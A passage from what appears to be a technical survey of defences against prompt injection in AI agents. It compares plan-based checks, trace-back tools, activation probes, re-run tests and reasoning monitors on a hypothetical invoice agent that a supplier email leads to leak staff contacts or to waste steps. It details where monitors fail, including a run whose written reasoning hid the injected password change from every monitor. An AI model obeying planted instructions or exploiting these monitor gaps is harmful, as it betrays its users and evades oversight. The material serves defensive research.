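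Meta built a similar check into LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards for agents. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the check examines the whole record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, for signs that the agent has departed from the user's stated objective. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that the check detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5%. LlamaFirewall as a whole reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but it also includes a filter for injected text, so not all of that reduction is due to the check. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the check as still experimental, though Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

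OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check that examines each tool call before it runs and each result afterwards. The check returns a confidence score from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches the developer's threshold. OpenAI tested it on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing an action or result that didn't fit the request. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% of these and GPT-5 caught 99.8%. GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that rate.

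These results are better than Meta's, but the test may have been easier. In OpenAI's examples, an agent that should report the weather also tries to wire money, and one that should schedule a meeting also requests a list of bank accounts. A contacts search that a supplier's email presents as part of its billing procedure fits the request much better than these actions do. The check also adds a delay. With the default model, half of the checks took 1.5 seconds or longer, so checking the invoice job's five calls and five results would add about 15 seconds. That hardly matters when the job runs at night, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer.

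A checker that sees only the request and the call can't tell where the arguments came from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) therefore gives its reviewing model the source of each argument in a high-risk call, with an excerpt from the tool result that supplied it. The reviewer could then see that the recipient of an outgoing message came from a supplier's email, and could read the false procedure that surrounded the address. But the reviewer is also a language model, so the planted text might mislead it too. Its instructions warn that an agent may follow text it has read but attribute the argument's value to the user's prompt.

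### Comparing each call with a plan

A third design uses the request and the tool descriptions to produce a list of expected calls, or a record of where each argument should come from, before the agent reads any untrusted text. During the run, a program compares each call with this list or record. Systems such as CaMeL use a plan to block calls, but a monitor can also treat a departure from the plan as a warning.

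*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines injection formally by comparing two agents that run the same plan, a finite list of commands. The reference agent only carries out the plan, while the other can also make calls or run programs that the plan does not contain. These additions are the injection. Practical systems are less strict than this definition, which, read strictly, would also cover lengthening a run with repeated calls, since reading an invoice one extra time adds to the plan just as searching contacts does.

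Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use a planning model that sees the user's request and the available tools but no outside content. It produces a set of expected calls with their arguments. Each call the agent makes then has one of three outcomes:

- **The call matches one in the set.** The program lets it run.
- **The tool is not in the set.** The program blocks the call.
- **The tool is in the set but the arguments differ.** A language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as another way of writing a date, or changes what the user wanted.

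The PlanGuard paper tests its defense on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent. The agent was told to obey any command in a tool result, which made the test harder. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. Its false alarm rate was 1.49%. When the program blocked every difference in arguments instead of consulting the second model, false alarms rose to 27% on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other.

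The method therefore relies heavily on the second model, and would rely on it even more in the invoice job. The planner can't know the identifiers of three emails before the agent has listed the inbox, so every request to open one would differ from the plan and need the second model's judgement. That judgement is less well protected than the plan, because the second model reads the agent's reasoning, which planted text may already have influenced.

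*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles unknown arguments by planning a graph of calls. An arrow from one call to another shows that the second needs the first one's result. The planner leaves unknown arguments blank, and the agent fills them in during the run. After planning, the agent can add calls that only read, but not calls that change anything, such as sending a message. An and colleagues argue that extra reading is safe even when an injection causes it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the defense reduced the average attack success rate over four kinds of attack from 13.16% to 0.69%. Without an attack, the agent completed 67.0% of tasks with the defense and 68.0% without it.

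That permission to read helps with ordinary work. In a separate test, the agent completed 69% of its tasks with it and 52% without it. But both kinds of attack described in this report remain possible under it. The invoice agent could search the contacts, open payroll messages or reread its invoices, because the rule covers what a tool does, not how often the agent uses it. Under the instructions for adding calls, the agent is even supposed to inspect any links, documents or unread emails that a tool result mentions, so an email that mentions more material can lengthen the run without giving an order.

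### When the plan can't be known in advance

Plan-based designs do well on AgentDojo partly because its tasks are predictable. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan midway. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such a change. These tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

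| Defence, with an agent running GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT (a plan, with a model that can approve changes) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter (a list of tools chosen at the start) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent (rules about tools, updated during the run) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL (a fixed program) | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's protected agent had completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, so the kind of task makes a large difference. This suggests that ordinary runs of open-ended tasks often depart from the initial plan. A monitor that only raised an alarm at these departures would not stop the work, but it would raise many false alarms.

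*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full plan with a prediction one step ahead. Each time the agent chooses a call, it also predicts which tools it might use next, before it sees the result of the current call. The prediction adapts to what the agent has learned. On a measure of planning effectiveness, one-step predictions scored 59% to 72% without an attack, depending on the model, while full plans scored 10% to 16%. Under attack, one-step predictions scored 54% to 70% and full plans scored zero.

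An unexpected tool does not by itself count as an attack. ActGuard looks for the outside text that caused the surprise by hiding one passage at a time and measuring how the probabilities of the tools change. Ignoring an adjustment for the length of tool names, the score for a passage s is

Δ(s) = log(P(a) / Pₛ(a)) − log(P(b) / Pₛ(b)),

where a is the tool the agent chose, b is the likeliest of the predicted tools, P is a tool's probability with the full context, and Pₛ is its probability with the passage hidden. Suppose the contacts search has a probability of 60% with a supplier's false procedure in the context and 2% without it, while the spreadsheet tool has 30% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the score is log(30) − log(1/3), or about 4.5. A passage that affects neither probability scores zero. Any passage with a positive score goes to a second language model, which decides whether it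 is an injection. If so, ActGuard hides the passage and has the agent choose again.

ActGuard also checks calls to expected tools by searching the outside text for passages that resemble the call's arguments, which could reveal that a recipient's address came from an email. Wang and colleagues report low attack success on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and the agent completes about as many tasks as it does without an attack. One weakness is that a small separate model calculates the probabilities, so they only approximate the agent's own preferences. Another is that planted text can influence later predictions. The agent predicts its next tool before it reads a poisoned email, but the email is already in its context when it makes the following prediction.

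### Tracing an alert back to its source

An alert about one suspicious call leaves open what caused it and what else the agent did. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, work backwards from such a call through the logs. Suppose the invoice agent's owner discovers a message to an unknown address. AgentTracer would proceed as follows:

1. **Find the relevant part of the log.** It locates the outgoing message and takes the log from the user's last request up to that point.
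2. **Connect the calls.** It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to link each successful call to the information that prompted it. The contacts search would link back to the supplier's email, and the message to the contacts search.
3. **Mark the calls that don't fit.** A language model turns the request into a set of authorised actions, including reasonable preparation such as finding and opening a file. It then checks the action, the target and any conditions for each call.
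4. **Follow the marked calls backwards.** If the chain ends at outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection, with its source and the steps that followed. If not, it treats the problem as something else, such as a mistake by the agent.

The links are needed because harmful and legitimate calls often alternate. In one of the paper's examples, an agent downloads a software release and uploads it to a code repository as requested, but along the way it registers an attacker's access key and clears its own memory. With the links, the owner could trace an alert about the cleared memory back to the key, which they need to revoke.

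Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks based on AgentDyn and InjecAgent, hidden among logs of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary calls. AgentTracer recognised 97% of the attacks as injections and found the exact entry point in 94%. On average, it recovered 90% of the attack's steps, and 94% of the steps it reported belonged to the attack. In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94%, the best competing method in 76%, and Codex, working directly from the logs, in 70%.

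These results assume that someone has already identified a suspicious call. The matching step alone would make a poor alarm. In 100 runs without an injection, it marked 38 of 394 links between calls as departures from the request. The researchers judged that 25 of these were real departures by the agent and excluded them, leaving 13 false marks among the remaining 369 links, or 3.5%. An owner who treated every mark as an alarm would still receive 38 alarms, spread over as many as 38 of the 100 runs.

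AgentTracer also depends on a record of the agent's reasoning, which not every agent provides. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by their order in the log instead of using this record, accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%. For instructions that persist in memory, they propose tracing a saved note back to the earlier session that created it. In a first test on 45 such cases, they found the entry point more than 85% of the time, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

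### The same designs on two attacked invoice runs

The widened run from earlier shows where these designs are strong. A supplier's email describes a false billing procedure, and the agent searches the contacts and sends a list of accounts staff to an outside address. In the lengthened run, a planted sentence gets the agent to keep reopening the same three invoices after it has entered the correct totals. The table gives likely results inferred from how each design works, since nobody has published a test of the designs on these two runs.

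| Design | Widened run | Lengthened run |
|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | Fires if the address is outside the known contacts | Unclear, because its training data has no such attack |
| Task Shield | Probably fires, unless the scoring model accepts the false procedure | Stays silent, because rereading an invoice relates to the task |
| OpenAI's check | Probably fires on the outgoing message | Stays silent, because the calls are reasonable |
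| PlanGuard | Fires on the contacts search | Probably stays silent, because opening these messages fits the plan |
| IPIGuard | Allows the contacts search but stops the message | Stays silent, because the calls only read |
| ActGuard | Probably fires on the contacts search | Probably stays silent, because the agent has come to expect more reading |
| AgentTracer | Traces the message back to the email | Finds no departure, because the request authorises the reading |

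These designs don't address the lengthened run because they check for other things. OpenAI's documentation states that its check does not flag reasonable actions, "even if suboptimal". PlanGuard compares calls against a reference set, so a call that matches once will match every time it is repeated. AgentTracer excludes failed calls from its analysis, so it would also miss a tool that keeps an agent busy with errors.

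The published tests do not fill this gap. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, which provide most of the attacks in these tests, count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the attacker's goal. DriftNet's data has six families of attack, including data theft, direct harm and altered arguments, but none meant to waste steps. Its runs are also only 3 to 11 steps long, while a typical termination-poisoning attack would produce 12 to 18 steps in the invoice job. OpenAI's test covers unrelated calls, harmful operations and leaked data, and Meta designed its check to detect hijacked goals. The studies of lengthening described earlier tested text filters, tool reviewers and safety judges instead.

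Jia and colleagues recognise the problem. In one of their examples, a user asks how to prepare a single dish, and the menu contains a planted request for instructions and costs for every dish. They point out that complying would waste tokens and reveal unnecessary information. But their experiments use only attacks with a separate harmful goal, so they don't show whether the scoring would detect an attack like this one.

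If the plan also specified how often each call should occur, a monitor could detect some lengthening of the run. The plan for the invoice job would contain one call to list emails, three to open them and one to write the result. A monitor that allowed one repeat of each call would raise an alarm the third time the agent opened the same email. It would also detect a hostile invoice scanner that requires several calls to produce one total. But it would raise false alarms when the mail server kept failing, and open-ended work would need a different rule.

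## Signals from the model's internal state, its reasoning and repeated runs

A log can show that the invoice agent opened the same email twice, but not why. The agent may have misread a total, or it may have followed a planted instruction to look again. To look for the cause, some monitors examine the model's internal state or the reasoning it writes before acting. Others rerun the agent's last step with part of the context changed.

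### Changes in the model's internal state

As a language model reads, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used them to detect task drift, a departure from what the user asked for. Their tool, TaskTracker, works in four steps:

1. It records the activations after the model has read the user's request.
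2. It gives the model the outside text and records the activations again.
3. It subtracts the first set of numbers from the second.
4. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned texts scores the difference.

The classifier can be a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it takes almost no compute to run. On six models, TaskTracker reached an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The training data contained only ordinary tasks inserted into passages, but the classifier also detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions.

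Those tests used questions about short passages, not agents that call tools. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on AgentDojo runs by eight models. Each probe used the activations just before the agent's next reply to estimate whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts absent from training. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported each model's best layer on this test.

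The models often obeyed injections that a probe could detect from their activations. When the program responded to a high probe score by starting Qwen3-8B's reasoning with a short warning, attack success on difficult tasks fell from 47.2% to 2.9%.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a flaw in the usual way of testing such probes. The clean examples come from other points in attacked runs, so they differ from the poisoned ones in position and length as well as content. A classifier given only seven position and length features, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had already raised a similar concern, about an agent that operates a computer through its screen, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*.

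Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in an unattacked run. They trained a second probe on such matched pairs and on harmless notices formatted like attacks. The table shows how often each probe raised an alarm at its default threshold (median across six models).

| What the agent has just read | Usual probe, familiar applications | Matched probe, familiar applications | Usual probe, new applications | Matched probe, new applications |
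|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same content without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| A harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| An attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The matched probe raises far fewer false alarms, but in new applications it misses many attacks written as plain text. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary tool results in the training applications, it caught 95% of the attacks the agent obeyed in familiar applications and 82% in new ones. The usual probe caught 79% in familiar applications and 80% in new ones.

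Companies typically use a probe to choose which tool results a slower check should examine. If 1% of results contain an attack, the usual probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million results to that check, and the matched probe would send 74,000. At one second per result, the check would take 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 with the matched one. Even with the matched probe, at most one in seven of the results sent would contain an attack. Even a correct alarm shows only that the agent has read planted text, which it may not obey.

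A probe needs access to a model's weights, which companies that rent a model usually lack. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read the records of other models' runs, and a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as probes on the models themselves. A company might therefore be able to run a small open model alongside a rented one and probe the small model instead.

### Repeating a step without the user's request

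If an agent is following planted text, it may make the same call even when nobody has asked it to do anything. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a test that needs no access to weights. After each tool result, the program does the following:

1. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it.
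2. It gives the model all the tool results so far and saves any calls the model requests, without running them.
3. It compares the real agent's next call with every saved call and raises an alarm if two are similar enough.

Suppose a supplier's email tells the reader to send a list of accounts staff to an outside address. The copy that is only summarising the email would also try to send the list, so the real agent's message would match the copy's. In an ordinary run, the copy has no reason to write to the spreadsheet.

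On 629 AgentDojo attack cases with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%. It raised false alarms on 9 of 97 unattacked tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are real risks, but an owner who makes them would still have to handle the alarms. The test makes one extra model call per step, which roughly doubles the cost.

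The results on Llama 3.3 70B are less consistent. Zhu and colleagues report that attack success fell from 28.5% to 1.3%. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller fall, from 15.5% to 10.5%, in a later comparison with a somewhat different set of attacks.

### Finding the text that caused a call

AttriGuard, He and colleagues' own method, keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text instead. A language model rewrites each tool result to keep the facts but remove sentences addressed to the reader and structures that look like commands. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. AttriGuard then gives the agent the same request and record of past calls, with the rewritten results, and asks it to choose its next call again.

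A call passes if the second attempt contains the same tool with the same arguments. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the request. The program blocks anything else and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of four standard kinds of attack from 16.9% to zero against Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero against Llama 3.3 70B. It also increased average running time from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who know about them, and He et al. confirmed this for AttriGuard, MELON and several others.

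Long tasks are also a problem for AttriGuard, because every legitimate call has to pass its check. On travel tasks, which need up to 18 calls, Llama completed roughly 20% fewer with AttriGuard than without it.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove text and measure the effect on a call's probability, as ActGuard does, but they also test the user's request. For each part X, either the request or a single tool result, they calculate

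Δ(X) = log P(call with the full context) − log P(call without X).

Suppose the outgoing message has a probability of 50% with the full context, 40% without the user's request and 0.5% without the supplier's email. With natural logarithms, the request scores 0.2 and the email scores 4.6. CausalArmor flags any tool result that scores higher than the request. It then cleans that result, hides the reasoning the agent has written since reading it, and asks the agent to choose its action again.

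A small open model calculates the probabilities, so the owner doesn't need the agent's weights. In a simulated shop with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, and conversations without an attack took 38% longer. CausalArmor limits its overhead by checking only sensitive calls, such as those that write, send or execute something.

However, a legitimate call can also depend heavily on a tool result. For example, an agent asked to pay Alice may have to look up her account number. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 pairs of cases in which the authorised action was identical and only the source of one value changed, from the user's request to a legitimate tool. They rebuilt CausalArmor's score from its description and calculated it with two models. With both models, changing the source made the legitimate action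 look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. On average, this change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold that raised no false alarms caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one model and 37.5% with the other.

This matters for the invoice agent, whose totals always come from emails. When CausalArmor raises an alarm, it cleans the text and retries instead of ending the run, which limits the damage from a false alarm. A program that blocked every flagged call might refuse to write a correct total.

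Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard on their cases, and it blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but AttriGuard clearly did not separate authorised actions from unauthorised ones. In 57.5% of the unauthorised cases, the second attempt produced exactly the same call, so AttriGuard allowed it without further review.

AttriGuard did better in complete runs of 14 ordinary tasks. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The agent went on to do what the user had authorised in 12 of the 13 cases where the program blocked an unauthorised call, but in none of the 9 where it blocked a legitimate one.

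### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which may show them adopting a new goal. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when an agent decides to follow an injection. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first read the planted text, then let it continue from there several times. Let p be the chance of obeying from one such point and p̄ the average over all points. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already settled when the agent reads the injection is

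V = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

V is 1 if the agent always obeys from some points and never from others, and 0 if it obeys half the time from every point.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it, so reasoning leaves more of the decision open. On banking tasks, 66% of the variation was settled once the agent had read the injection, 78% after 30% of the reasoning and 84% halfway through. A monitor therefore has a chance to act before the harmful call. Reasoning reduced attack success from 42% to 32% for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

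Jia and colleagues then gave other models the reasoning written so far and asked how likely the agent was to obey the planted instruction. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked an obedient run above a resistant one from the same starting point. Given the first 30% of the reasoning on banking tasks, GPT-4o did no better than guessing (0.50), although that reasoning contained enough information for a score of about 0.78. Across all the tests, three stronger monitors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came within 0.03 to 0.17 of the best achievable score. The monitors had an advantage in these tests because the researchers told them what the planted instruction was.

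An agent's discussion of an injection in its reasoning is a poor sign that it will obey the injection. Agents discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they obeyed, but also in nearly half of the runs where they resisted. The reasoning can also leave out the injected goal. In one run, the agent wrote that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It never mentioned a password, but then followed the planted instruction to change the account password. Every monitor that read this reasoning rated obedience as very unlikely.

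A more reliable method was to let the agent continue four times from the same point in its reasoning and have a second model judge the resulting tool calls. With GPT-5 as the judge, this came within 0.04 of the best achievable score in every test, although GPT-5 was not given the planted instruction. The continuations need a sandboxed copy of the tools if the harmful call might come several turns later. Judging only the agent's actual call was also very accurate with a strong judge, but it gives no advance warning.

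### Whether these signals could reveal a lengthened run

All of these studies tested injections that give the agent a separate goal. None tested termination poisoning, so the last column of the table is analysis rather than a test result. The column's example is an invoice agent that has entered three correct totals but keeps reopening emails because one of them mentions further stages of checking.

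| Method | Needs model weights? | Extra work | Likely result on the lengthened run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Yes, for the agent's model or an open one that reads its log | A small calculation per tool result | May flag the email, but not the later repeats |
| MELON | No | One model call per step | Detects the repeats only if the email orders them |
| AttriGuard | No | A rewrite and a model call per step, sometimes a judge | May block the first needless call |
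| CausalArmor | Only for the small scoring model | A batch of scores before each sensitive call | Misses the repeats, because opening an email isn't a sensitive call |
| Reasoning monitor | No, but it needs the written reasoning | One model call per check | May notice an unsupported reason to continue |
| Simulated continuations | No, but the program must restart the agent mid-reasoning | Several agent runs and judgements per check | Probably accepts the calls, unless the judge looks for needless work |

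A claim that work remains may leave a weaker trace in the activations than a direct instruction does. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that TaskTracker reacted more to questions phrased as direct instructions than to the same questions occurring naturally in text. A probe that has learned to rely on position could also raise an alarm late in any long run, even without an attack, and this might be mistaken for detecting that an attack had lengthened the run.

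MELON assumes that a planted call no longer depends on the user's request, but here it does. Without the request to enter totals, a model that reads about further checking is unlikely to reopen an invoice. Repeated calls also caused about 15% of the misses that Zhu and colleagues examined. In those cases, the real agent used results it already had, while the copy requested them again, so the calls didn't match.

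AttriGuard is more likely to catch the first needless call than later ones. In the second attempt, the agent sees a record showing that the spreadsheet is finished and a weakened version of the email, so it may stop. But the rewritten email still says that more stages remain. After several needless checks, the record also includes those checks, which makes another one look normal. He et al. found that the attacks AttriGuard still missed had planted goals that could pass for a step in the user's task, and checking a total is such a goal.

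A re-run test for injections that lengthen a run could compare how often the agent stops, instead of which call it makes. If a simpler signal raises an alarm, the program could return to the moment when the spreadsheet was complete and ask the agent for its next reply eight times with the suspect email in the context and eight times with only the total from that email. If the agent requested another call in seven of the first eight replies and one of the second eight, the email would be the likely cause. If the email had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur only about 0.5% of the time. The program wouldn't have to run any tools, since it only needs to check whether each reply contains a call.

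The test needs repeated runs because a single re-run can mislead. Jia and colleagues found that two runs of a reasoning agent from the same point could disagree up to 35% of the time. The test would also fail against a hostile tool that withholds a total, because the agent needs that total either way.

A reasoning monitor could instead identify the steps the agent still plans to take and check whether the user required them. Looking for suspicious behaviour in general is probably not enough, since models that checked their own runs in the 658-fold simulation rarely reported a problem. Checking whether the user required each step suits the invoice job, where a further stage of checking appears only in a supplier's email. It would help less with an open-ended request, which could itself justify another check.
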